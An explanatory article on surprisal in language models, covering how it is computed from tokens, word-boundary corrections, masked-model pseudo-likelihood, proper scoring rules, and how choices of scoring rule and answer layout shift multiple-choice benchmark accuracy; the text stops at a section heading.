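# Surprisal as a score for language models, and how it relates to human reading and acceptability judgements

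## Surprisal and how it is computed from a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting what comes next. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of such a probability, so less likely text has higher surprisal. People who test language models use it to score multiple-choice questions, counting the option with the lowest surprisal as the model's answer. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, use it to predict how long a reader will spend on each word. Linguists use it to compare a model's knowledge of grammar with people's judgements of which sentences sound acceptable. The same measure may not suit all of these uses, and some of the disagreement about it concerns details of how researchers compute it.

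For an item that follows some context, the definition is:

surprisal(item | context) = −log P(item | context)

An item with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and as the probability falls towards 0, the surprisal grows without limit. The base of the logarithm sets the unit. With base 2, the unit is the bit. Heads from a fair coin has a surprisal of one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. With the natural logarithm (base e), the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Software for language models generally returns natural logarithms, so researchers divide by 0.693 to get bits.

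Surprisal uses a logarithm so that the surprisals of the words in a sentence add up to the surprisal of the whole sentence. By the chain rule, the probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This holds even when the words depend on each other. A logarithm turns this product into a sum, and it is the only continuous function that does, apart from the choice of base. Each word's surprisal is therefore its contribution to the total.

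Suppose a model gives the three words of a short sentence the probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, each in the context of the words before it. Their surprisals are 2, 3 and 1 bits, for a total of 6 bits. The probability of the sentence is the product of the three probabilities, 1/64, which equals 2 to the power −6. A full calculation would also include the surprisal of the sentence ending there. The average surprisal is 2 bits per word, and 2 raised to that average gives the perplexity, which is 4. This means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. In nats the total would be 4.16, but the perplexity would still be 4.

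### From tokens to a number

Hardly any current model works in words. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. An autoregressive model, such as those in the GPT family, then predicts each token from the tokens to its left. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation as their testing library, lm-eval, performs it. It gives the probability of a continuation, for example a candidate answer, after a context such as a question:

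1. Tokenise the context and the continuation and join them, leaving off the very last token, because the model need not predict anything after it.
2. Run the model once. At every position it outputs a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.
3. Turn the logits into log-probabilities with the log-softmax function, which rescales them so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1.
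4. At each position of the continuation, look up the log-probability of the token that actually comes there, and add these up.

The log probabilities of the continuation's tokens sum to log P(continuation | context), and the surprisal is the negative of this sum. The researcher supplies the whole string, so the model generates no text and computes its predictions for all positions in a single run.

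Tokenisation can cause errors in computing surprisal. Tokenising a context and a continuation separately does not always give the same tokens as tokenising them together, and a stray space at the end of a prompt can produce a split that was rare in the model's training text. lm-eval avoids most of these problems by moving the space to the start of the continuation.

Perplexity can mislead when comparing models, because it averages over tokens and different models split the same text into different tokens. If two models both give a passage a total surprisal of 600 bits, but one tokeniser splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the averages are 6 and 4 bits per token and the perplexities are 64 and 16, even though the models predicted the passage equally well. Biderman and colleagues therefore also report perplexity per word and bits per byte, which divides the total surprisal by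 the size of the text in bytes. When a text is longer than a model can take in, lm-eval splits it into separate chunks, and the first tokens of each chunk are hard to predict because they have so little context. Overlapping the chunks reduces this problem but requires more computation.

### Masked models

Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides, instead of predicting from left to right. The chain rule cannot combine these predictions into a sentence probability, because it uses the probability of each token given only the tokens before it.

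For masked language models, the usual substitute for log-likelihood is the pseudo-log-likelihood. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, compute it by masking each token of a sentence in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens, each given all the others. Exponentiating the negative average of these log-probabilities gives a pseudo-perplexity. The method needs a separate copy of the sentence for every token, so it takes more computation than the single run of an autoregressive model, but it does work for ranking sentences. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs (two near-identical sentences of which only one is grammatical), masked models scored this way beat GPT-2 by up to 3.9 percentage points.

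The score is still not a probability, and the difference matters when the tokeniser splits a word. BERT's tokeniser cuts "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When any one of these is hidden, the model can easily guess it from the other two, so all three look highly predictable even where the word itself would be a surprise. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, measured this effect on short sentences about people and objects, in which BERT's tokeniser split about a fifth of the words. Under the original score, sentences with more tokens came out as less surprising, although they would be expected to be more surprising. Kauf and Ivanova instead hid the target token together with the later pieces of the same word, so that the model had to predict each piece without seeing the ones after it. This restored the expected relation to length and brought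 BERT's scores closer to GPT-2's.

The remedy makes less difference on BLiMP, as expected, since the sentences in each pair share most of their words. It raised the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scored higher from 84.2% to 84.7% for the smaller BERT model, and from 85.4% to 86.7% for the smaller version of RoBERTa, a later masked model. Hiding the whole word at once lowered BERT's share to 83.1%. The choice of score is most likely to mislead when only one sentence in a pair contains rare words.

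### Words that split into pieces

Autoregressive models have their own problem with split words, which much of the reading research overlooked. Many tokenisers, including GPT-2's, attach the space between two words to the front of the second one, so nothing marks where a word ends until the next token. Nair and Oh (2026) give an example in *Clozing the Gap*. If "carpet" splits into "car" and "pet", its probability is P(car) × P(pet | car). That product can never exceed P(car), so "carpet" can never get a higher probability than "car", whatever the context.

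For example, suppose that after "She spilled wine on the", the token "car" has probability 0.10 and "pet" follows it with probability 0.90. "Carpet" then gets 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and "car" gets 0.10. But 0.10 is the probability of all words that begin with the token "car", including "carpet", so adding the two counts the 0.09 twice. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) proved that probabilities computed this way can sum to more than one over all words.

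Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found the same problem independently, and both pairs arrived at essentially the same correction:

P(word | context) = P(tokens of the word | context) × P(boundary | context and word) ÷ P(boundary | context)

Here P(boundary) is the combined probability of all tokens that start a new word (Pimentel and Meister also include the end of the text). It is a sum of entries in output distributions that the model has already computed, so the correction takes almost no extra computation. In the example, if a boundary follows "car" with probability 0.10 and follows "the" with probability close to 1, then the probability of "car" drops to 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Its surprisal rises from 3.3 to 6.6 bits, and "carpet", at about 3.5 bits, is now correctly the likelier word.

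Without the correction, the extra 3.3 bits are added to the surprisal of whatever word follows "car", because the model also gives probability to "pet" as a continuation. Across a whole sentence the boundary terms cancel except at the two ends, so the correction barely changes sentence scores and perplexities. It matters for predicting reading times word by word, because it changes how surprisal is divided between words. The correction also fits self-paced reading, where participants press a key to reveal each new word, so a reader looking at "car" already knows that the word is complete. Tokenisers that mark the ends of words mostly avoid the problem, though some of them leave a word unmarked before punctuation or at the end of a text.

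Pimentel and Meister list several well-known studies that contain the error, including some by Pimentel or by Oh and Schuler, but found that the conclusions they rechecked still held. The effect is sharpest in garden-path sentences, whose opening suggests a wrong analysis that a later word rules out. In the sentences that Oh and Schuler examined, GPT-2 gave a high probability to a comma after the word "room". When no comma came, the uncorrected calculation added the surprisal of its absence to the next word, "turned", which is the word that rules out the wrong analysis. The correction reduced the slowdown predicted for the two words after "turned".

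The two pairs disagree about whether the correction improves predictions of reading times on ordinary text. Oh and Schuler found that corrected surprisal predicted reading times less well on two collections of English reading data. Pimentel and Meister used those two collections and two more, and found a small improvement that was consistent across models taken together. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the regressions included different additional predictors, but nobody seems to have settled the question. The case for the correction holds either way, because the uncorrected figures are not word probabilities. Nair and Oh apply it routinely.

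### Which models a researcher can measure

Surprisal is computed the same way for any autoregressive model, but its meaning depends on how the model was trained. A base model is trained only to predict text, so its probabilities estimate how text like its training data continues. Instruction tuning trains a base model further to follow requests and hold conversations, which shifts probability towards the replies its developers want. High surprisal from a tuned model may therefore mean that a string is odd English, or only that an assistant would be unlikely to write it. Biderman and colleagues consider probability-based scoring particularly useful for base models and weaker models, which can rank the right answer highest without being able to write a usable reply. For chat models, they think generated text is a better guide to performance in practice.

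The other limit is access to a model's probabilities. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone with enough computing power can follow the steps above to compute the surprisal of any string. GPT-2, BERT and Pythia, a family of models in many sizes, all have published weights, which is surely part of why this research uses them so often. A researcher who uses a model through a company's interface sees only what the company returns. Biderman and colleagues complained in 2024 that many such interfaces withheld log-probabilities or severely restricted them, and access has, if anything, got worse since then.

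Google announced support for log-probabilities in Gemini models in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). About a year later a developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that they still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. According to the reply on Google's forum, the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Anthropic's interface for software written to work with OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

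It is less clear which OpenAI models provide log-probabilities. In *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, OpenAI cautions that the available settings differ between models, especially newer reasoning models. Developers who ran tests for the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but several of these models returned server errors when asked for more than one alternative token. According to EvoLink, which resells access to models, OpenAI has removed the log-probabilities setting for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

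Even a working interface of this kind gives less information than the model's weights. It covers only the tokens that the model generates and a limited number of the most likely alternatives at each position (at most 20 in OpenAI's case). That is often enough to compare the letters A, B, C and D as answers to a question, but it does not give the surprisal of a sentence that the researcher has chosen unless every token in the sentence is among the most likely tokens at its position.

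## Theoretical reasons for ranking answers by log-probability

The term "scoring rule" has two meanings in this field, and surprisal is used in both senses. Statisticians mean a rule for grading a forecaster's probabilities once the outcome is known. People who test language models mean a formula that turns the model's probabilities into a choice among candidate answers. A well-known theorem gives a good reason to grade forecasts by surprisal, but it supports ranking answers by surprisal only under a further assumption, which often fails.

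### Grading a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q(i) to each possible outcome i. The logarithmic rule penalizes the forecaster by −log q(outcome), the surprisal of the outcome that occurs. Statisticians usually trace the rule to *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), in which Good was looking for a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates.

The rule encourages accuracy because of how the penalty averages out. If the true probabilities are p(i), the expected penalty is:

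−Σ p(i) log q(i) = −Σ p(i) log p(i) + Σ p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, the average surprisal for someone who knows the true probabilities. It does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra penalty for reporting q when the truth is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p, because ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. So the forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities.

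If the true chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has a log loss of 0.357 nats when it rains and 1.204 when it stays dry, which averages 0.611. A forecaster who reports 0.9 has a loss of only 0.105 nats when it rains but 2.303 when it stays dry, which averages 0.765. The difference between the averages, 0.154 nats, is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the second forecast.

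Gneiting and Raftery's review *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007) sets out the general theory. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the true probabilities are, no report has a better expected score than those probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which sums squared errors over all outcomes. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's score were the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. If the chance of rain were 0.7, reporting 0.7 would score 0.58 on average, while reporting certain rain would score 0.70.

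A language model's training loss is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next, so training scores the model as a forecaster under the logarithmic rule. Because this rule is strictly proper, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how such text really continues. By the chain rule, the same holds for whole strings. Gneiting and Raftery point out that maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, is a special case of choosing parameters by a proper scoring rule, and that with enough data it recovers the true parameters if the model can represent them.

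Real models only approximate this ideal. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, reports that even the largest GPT-2 model underfitted its training text. The theory still supports reading a base model's log-probabilities as estimates of how likely a continuation is.

### Ranking candidate answers

When a researcher ranks the candidate answers a to a question x by log P(a | x), the score depends only on whether the top answer is correct. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper. In the rain example, reports of 0.7 and 0.9 get the same score because both rank rain first. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't show whether the probabilities are well judged or overconfident. To grade the probabilities themselves, a researcher can rescale them to add up to 1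 over the options and apply the Brier score, which Biderman and colleagues suggest as a smoother measure than accuracy.

The case for ranking is mostly practical. Any answer can be worded correctly in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluation. Ranking a fixed list of options avoids it. If the model writes its own reply, a program has to extract the answer, and a correct answer can be marked wrong because its format was unexpected. Ranking suits base models because it doesn't require them to write a reply.

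Ranking also takes little computation. It needs at most one run of the model per option, and a single-token option needs no run of its own, because its probability is already in the output for another option. Ranking involves no random sampling, so repeating the test should give the same answers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, points out a small exception: differences in hardware or in how many questions the computer processes at once can change the rounding, which may flip the choice between two nearly tied options.

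Finally, ranking by log-probability uses the quantity that the model was trained to estimate. This argument is the easiest to overrate, because it shows only that the probabilities are meaningful, not that the most probable answer is correct.

### Early use

*A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) is an influential early example of ranking answers by probability. It tested language models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. One of the sentences is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Trinh and Le replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chose the noun that gave the more probable sentence. Guessing would get 50%, and the best earlier system had reached 52.8%. A combination of 14 of their language models reached 63.7%. Four of the 14 had trained on web documents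 chosen for their overlap with the test questions, though not with the answers. The other ten together reached 61.5%.

Trinh and Le compared full scoring, which uses the probability of the whole sentence, with partial scoring, which uses only the probability of the words after the substituted noun. For a single word-level model, partial scoring was more accurate (56.4% against 53.8%). Full scoring went wrong mainly at the noun, whose probability is calculated without the rest of the sentence, so one noun could score higher just because it was more likely to come next. Partial scoring leaves out that comparison and measures how probable "is too big" is after each noun. Full scoring did better on a smaller set of 60 questions, but Trinh and Le attributed this to the size of the set.

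Radford and colleagues used the same method with GPT-2 in 2019 and answered 70.7% of the Winograd questions correctly. They also ranked words by probability on the Children's Book Test, in which the model chooses one of ten options to fill a gap in a story, and got 93.3% of the common nouns right.

In 2020, OpenAI applied the method to ordinary exam questions with GPT-3. According to Gu and colleagues, the now familiar format for full-answer scoring came from this work. The prompt contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the researcher adds each option in turn and measures its probability, so the model never sees the list of options. GPT-3 did much better with this method than when the options were listed in the prompt. Label scoring, which lists the options and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, became more common as models learned to handle that format.

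### Why the most probable answer can be wrong

If a model gave the probability that each option is correct, picking the option with the highest probability would minimise errors, since the chance of an error is one minus the probability of the chosen option. But language models are trained to predict which text comes next, and the theorem about honest forecasts applies only to those predictions. Picking the most probable string therefore minimises errors only where the most likely continuation is also the option most likely to be correct.

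GPT-2's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, show that the most probable next word can be the wrong answer. Radford and colleagues found that most of the model's errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. The input did not indicate that the next word had to be the last one. When they filtered out very common function words, which rarely end a sentence, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 63.2%, with no change to the model.

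People also write things that are false. When Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 generate answers to factual questions, eight of its thirty most confident answers were wrong. For example, it gave a probability of 59.2% to California as the largest US state by land mass. Still, the answers to which it gave higher probabilities were much more likely to be correct. It answered only 4.1% of all the questions correctly, but 63.1% of the 1% on which it was most confident.

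Even when the model has the right idea, the wording can interfere. For a string that expresses a single idea, the log-probability splits into two parts:

log P(string | question) = log P(idea | question) + log P(string | idea, question)

A tester mostly wants the first part, which measures how likely a writer is to give that answer. The second part measures how likely the writer is to use those exact words. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) make essentially this argument in *Surface Form Competition*, where they distinguish giving probability to a string that represents an option from selecting the concept behind it. The second part depends on several things that have little to do with whether an answer is correct.

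Shorter answers tend to have higher total log-probabilities, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. If the tokens in two answers have an average surprisal of 2 nats, a two-token answer scores −4 and a six-token answer scores −12, which makes the shorter one about 3,000 times as probable. When one option is the beginning of another, such as "Paris" and "Paris, France", the shorter option can never score lower unless the researcher also includes the probability that the answer ends there. For the same reason, "carpet" could never score higher than "car" in the uncorrected word probabilities.

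The frequency of the answer matters as well. By Bayes' theorem:

log P(a | x) = log P(a) + log P(x | a) − log P(x)

The last term, log P(x), is the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on how well the answer fits the question, P(x | a), and how common the answer is, P(a). An answer that is 100 times as common as another gets a 4.6-nat advantage from P(a) alone.

The last problem is competition between synonyms. Suppose a question calls for a computer, and a model gives "computer" a probability of 0.30, "PC" 0.20 and "typewriter" 0.25. Together the two names for a computer have twice the probability of "typewriter", but if the test offers only "PC" and "typewriter", "typewriter" scores higher. Holtzman and colleagues give a real example from a commonsense test, which asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but much of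 the probability goes to "Bathtub", a good answer that the test does not list. A person who sees the options picks the one that makes sense, regardless of which words are missing from the list.

Holtzman and colleagues also found a way to remove the competition, by scoring the question instead of the answer. One item asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. GPT-3 gave the wrong answer, "it was crowded", the higher probability. When they reversed the sentences to "It was crowded so the bar closed" and "It was 3 AM so the bar closed", and compared the probability of "the bar closed" in each, the right answer scored higher. Changing the time to 3:30 lowered the log-probability of the answer in the original order from about −16 to about −20, although 3:30 is just as good an explanation. In the reversed order, the score stayed at about −12. The reversal works for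 the same reason as Trinh and Le's partial scoring. Both compare the probability of the same words in different contexts, so the wording of the scored text has no effect on the ranking.

### Normalised scores

Most test questions do not reverse so neatly. Researchers instead adjust the log-probability of each answer, and these are the usual formulas:

- **Raw:** log P(a | x)
- **Per token:** log P(a | x) ÷ number of tokens in a
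- **Per character or per byte:** log P(a | x) ÷ number of characters or bytes in a
- **Pointwise mutual information (PMI):** log P(a | x) − log P(a | u), where u is a neutral prompt such as "Answer:"

The per-token score picks the option with the lowest perplexity, so it depends on the tokeniser just as perplexity does. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters or bytes instead avoids this. The two counts are the same for plain English text, but accented letters and most other scripts take more than one byte per character.

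Dividing by length can overcorrect. An answer of two tokens, each with a log-probability of −2 nats, averages −2 per token. If a longer wording adds two tokens that are almost certain once the phrase has begun, at −0.1 nats each, the total falls slightly, from −4 to −4.2, but the average rises to −1.05. The average can therefore favour long set phrases. Gu and colleagues noticed that on a test whose only answers are "yes" and "no", dividing by the number of characters slightly improved some models' results simply because "yes" has one more letter.

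Length normalisation has no strong theory behind it, and Holtzman and colleagues found little explanation for why it works. They suggest that it may partly correct for how common an answer is in general. Tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common, so the number of tokens in an answer roughly indicates how improbable it is in general. However, the per-token score divides the log-probability by this number, whereas a proper correction would subtract a term for frequency.

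PMI does subtract. Bayes' theorem shows what it measures if u stands for no context at all:

log P(a | x) − log P(a) = log P(x | a) − log P(x)

For a given question, PMI ranks the options by how probable each one makes the question, as in the reversed sentences about the bar. Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates of P(a) vary wildly without context, so PMI needs a neutral prompt. Models rarely have to predict a short answer with nothing before it. A prompt that suits the task gives a steadier estimate, but the researcher has to choose that prompt too.

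One drawback of PMI is that it treats all options as equally likely to be correct before anyone reads the question. That seems reasonable for many exams, but PMI discards useful information where common answers are correct more often. Both Holtzman et al. and Gu et al. found that no single rule performs best on every benchmark. Linguists face a similar problem when they compare whole sentences, and one of their scores, SLOR, corrects for both word frequency and sentence length.

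An invented example shows how much can depend on the rule. Suppose a model gives these values, in nats, to three options:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after the question | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Length in tokens | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Log-probability after a neutral prompt | −2.5 | −5 | −10 |
| Raw score | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Per-token score | −2 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| PMI score | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

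A ranks first by raw score, B by per-token score and C by PMI. After the question, A is about 55 times as probable as C. But C is about 55 times as probable after the question as after the neutral prompt, while A is only 1.6 times as probable. "The model's answer" therefore has no definite meaning until the researcher chooses a rule. Researchers should choose it before seeing the results, because otherwise they could try all three and report whichever gave the best accuracy.

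Full-answer scoring, whatever the formula, scores each option without showing the model the others, so it cannot properly handle options like "none of the above" or "all of the above". Label scoring avoids this problem by showing the model all the options and scoring only their labels. Because the labels are usually single tokens with no synonyms, it also removes most of the problems with wording. However, the model has to be able to use the multiple-choice format, and it may assign a higher probability to one letter than another regardless of the question.

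## Benchmark experiments that vary the scoring method

In the invented example with three options, each formula gave a different answer. On real benchmarks, several groups have kept the model and questions fixed and changed only the scoring method, and accuracy often changed by ten points or more.

### Correcting for competing wordings

In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues compared raw, per-token and PMI scores on 16 test sets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Their version of PMI, domain-conditional PMI, takes its neutral prompt from the task, such as the word "because" for questions about causes. At every model size, PMI was best or joint best on most of the test sets, sometimes by a large margin. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the largest GPT-3 got 33.2% right with raw scores, 43.8% with per-token scores and 58.0% with PMI.

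PMI did much worse than per-token scoring on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the right continuation of a short passage. The largest GPT-3 got 53.5% with PMI and 77.2% with per-token scores. GPT-2 generated HellaSwag's wrong options, and Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many of them are on topic but strange in themselves. PMI discounts that strangeness, because a strange sentence is also improbable after the neutral prompt.

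The gains are better established than the explanation for them. If competition between synonyms lowers raw scores, reversing the sentences, as in the example of the bar that closed, should raise them. Holtzman and colleagues reversed all the questions in COPA, the test of causes and effects that the example comes from. Raw accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.0% for the largest GPT-2 but fell from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest GPT-3. With PMI and the original order, the largest GPT-3 reached 89.2%. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit, but the experiment doesn't show that synonyms were the whole problem.

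In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out an upper limit on the probability that unlisted synonyms of the answer options could hold. This limit is the probability left over after adding up those of the listed options. If it is smaller than the gap between the top two options, synonyms cannot have changed the answer. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remainder is 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45.

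Wiegreffe and colleagues then raised the total probability of the options by listing them in the prompt and adding solved examples. With two examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' answers on any of three benchmarks. Accuracy did not always rise with total probability. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the two rose together for the instruction-tuned model FLAN-T5 (a rank correlation of 1.00 across prompts). For curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 base models, the correlation was −0.84, so accuracy tended to fall when the options received more probability.

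The total probability a model gives to the answer options can rise without a similar rise in accuracy, because listing the options in the prompt makes those strings more likely without indicating which one is right. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the MMLU options without the question, the options' total probability rose from about zero to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed close to chance. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and the total probability by only 3.

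PMI always helped when the prompt left out the options, but it usually hurt the strongest instruction-tuned models. It also gives an answer that suits many different questions a lower score on each of them. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommended full-answer scoring with PMI for base models, and label scoring without normalisation for instruction-tuned ones. The models they tested are long out of date, but later studies still find that the best method depends on how capable the model is.

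### One question in three layouts

Most later comparisons use full-answer scoring, label scoring or a hybrid that lists the options but scores their full text. Here is a question adapted from one in Gu and colleagues:

| | Full-answer scoring | Label scoring | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question: What is Earth's core mostly made of? Answer: | Question: What is Earth's core mostly made of? A. basalt B. iron C. magma D. quartz Answer: | Question: What is Earth's core mostly made of? - basalt - iron - magma - quartz Answer: |
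| Text scored | basalt, iron, magma, quartz | A, B, C, D | basalt, iron, magma, quartz |

In the hybrid, the model can compare the options without having to match each one to a letter, but the length and frequency of the answers can still affect the ranking.

For full-answer scoring, Gu and colleagues' OLMES standard fixes one normalisation rule per dataset, based on tests of 15 base models:

| Score | Datasets | Reason |
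|---|---|---|
| PMI | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA | Answers are often unexpected phrases, such as "Whirlpool bath" |
| Per character | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, Social IQa | Best or close to best, and cheaper than PMI |
| Raw | BoolQ, WinoGrande | BoolQ's answers are "yes" and "no"; WinoGrande scores the same text in different contexts |

Per-character scores were best for all 15 models on HellaSwag, and PMI was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA. On MMLU, PMI was best slightly more often, but it needs a second probability for every option, so Gu and colleagues chose the rule that takes less computation. On average, the assigned rule scored at most 1.1 points lower on any dataset than the best rule for each model.

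Without a standard scoring method, results can differ much more. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, scored four models with the methods built into popular testing tools. On HellaSwag, Llama2-70B got 64.8% with raw scores and 83.8% after normalisation by length. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the same normalisation lowered its accuracy from 50.8% to 47.0%, and label scoring gave 25.1%. The method could also change which of two models scored higher. On OpenBookQA, Llama2-70B got 65.4% with raw scores and the much smaller Mistral-7B got 54.0%, but with label scoring Llama2-70B got 61.2% and Mistral-7B got 64.6%.

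Layout matters most for strong models. Gu and colleagues found that Llama3-70B answered 69.0% of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, correctly with full-answer scoring and 93.7% with label scoring. The eight weakest of their 15 models beat chance with full-answer scoring but did little better than chance with label scoring. The label scores of OLMo-7B-0424, a 7-billion-parameter model, stayed at chance on MMLU until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, and then overtook its full-answer scores.

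Published results can therefore mislead readers if they don't state the layout. One leaderboard that used full-answer scoring gave Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B nearly equal scores on ARC-Challenge, 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta, which developed both models, used label scoring and reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Gu and colleagues recommend running both layouts and keeping the better result for each model.

Label scoring also has weaknesses. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each question and its right answer fixed but varied how famous the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. When every wrong option was more famous than the right one, DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked one of the two most famous options on 66% of questions. Spreading its errors evenly over the three wrong options would have given about 46%. Its accuracy was almost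 the same as with randomly chosen wrong options (31.1% against 31.2%), so fame mostly affected which wrong answer it gave.

A second test made "none of the above" the right answer, an option that label scoring is supposed to handle. Qwen2.5-7B chose it on 3.2% of the questions, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it on 68.6%. Showing a model all the options therefore doesn't ensure that it will reject the others when they are all wrong.

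### Gradual gains that accuracy hides

Accuracy counts only whether the right option got the highest probability, whatever the layout. Suppose that during training the probability of the right option rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and then to 0.20, while one wrong option stays at 0.22. The probability of the right option has quadrupled, but the model's accuracy on that question is still zero. A further rise to 0.23 brings its accuracy to one.

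The probabilities of the wrong options can also change. If the right option rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while a wrong one rises from 0.15 to 0.35, the model's answer goes from correct to incorrect even though the right option has become more probable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identify this as the reason that benchmark accuracy is harder to predict than training loss. To forecast accuracy, a developer has to predict how much probability larger models will give to the right answer and to each of a few specific wrong ones.

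One alternative is to report the probability of the right option, called the answer probability. Another is to divide this by the total probability of all the options, which gives the conditional answer probability. Both can show gradual progress, but if a model learns to reply with one of the listed options and doubles the probability of each, its answer probability doubles while its conditional answer probability and accuracy stay the same.

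### Choosing a setup for small models

Developers may choose training data by training small models on several candidate collections of text and keeping the collection whose model scores best, so the scoring method can affect how they build a model. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice of data depends on the scoring method. They used 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The models had the same architecture and training setup and differed only in their training text. They tested 11 saved versions of each model, from different points in its training, on a pool of 80 tasks in the four languages.

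The experiments varied eight choices. Four applied to every task: the number of solved examples in the prompt, whether to use one prompt wording or several, how to rescale the scores, and how to average them across tasks. Three applied only to multiple-choice questions: the layout, the normalisation and the metric. The eighth applied to tasks with written answers, and was whether the model always produces its most probable next token or samples at random.

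Two reasonable-looking setups ranked the six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. One used full-answer scoring, raw log-probabilities and accuracy. The other used label scoring, per-character normalisation and answer probability, and the two also rescaled and averaged the scores differently. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.6, meaning that the setups ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 web collection came first under one setup and last under the other, while two models trained on machine-translated text rose from the bottom to the top.

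The second setup is probably less reliable, because label scoring works poorly for models of this size. When combined with answer probability, label scoring may partly reward a model for learning to reply with a letter. But a developer who had run only that setup would have had no obvious reason to doubt the result.

Nobody knows the true ranking of these models, so Qian and colleagues judged each setup by three signs of a useful measurement. Scores should rise as training goes on, they should stand well clear of guessing, and they should rank the models in a stable order from one saved version to the next. For each option they compared pairs of setups that differed in only one choice, and counted how often the option won. They repeated the exercise on three larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

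| Option | Win rate, 2B models | Win rate, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Full-answer scoring | 76% | 61% |
| Label scoring | 20% | 38% |

Accuracy and label scoring both became more useful as the models grew, though neither became better overall than its alternative. In Norwegian, the only language with a hybrid layout, the hybrid worked best for the larger models. Five solved examples worked better than none at both scales, several prompt wordings worked better than one, and per-character normalisation kept a small lead. PMI had been the best normalisation for separating small models from chance, with a win rate of 66% on that criterion, but the figure fell to 17% for the larger models. This fits Wiegreffe and colleagues' finding that PMI helps weaker models most.

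The evidence on small models is fairly strong, but Qian and colleagues acknowledge that three larger models are too few to settle how the choices change with size. They could compare layouts in only two of the four languages. Their criteria also favor tests with a steady signal, even though such tests can measure something narrow or unimportant.

### When the top label is not the written answer

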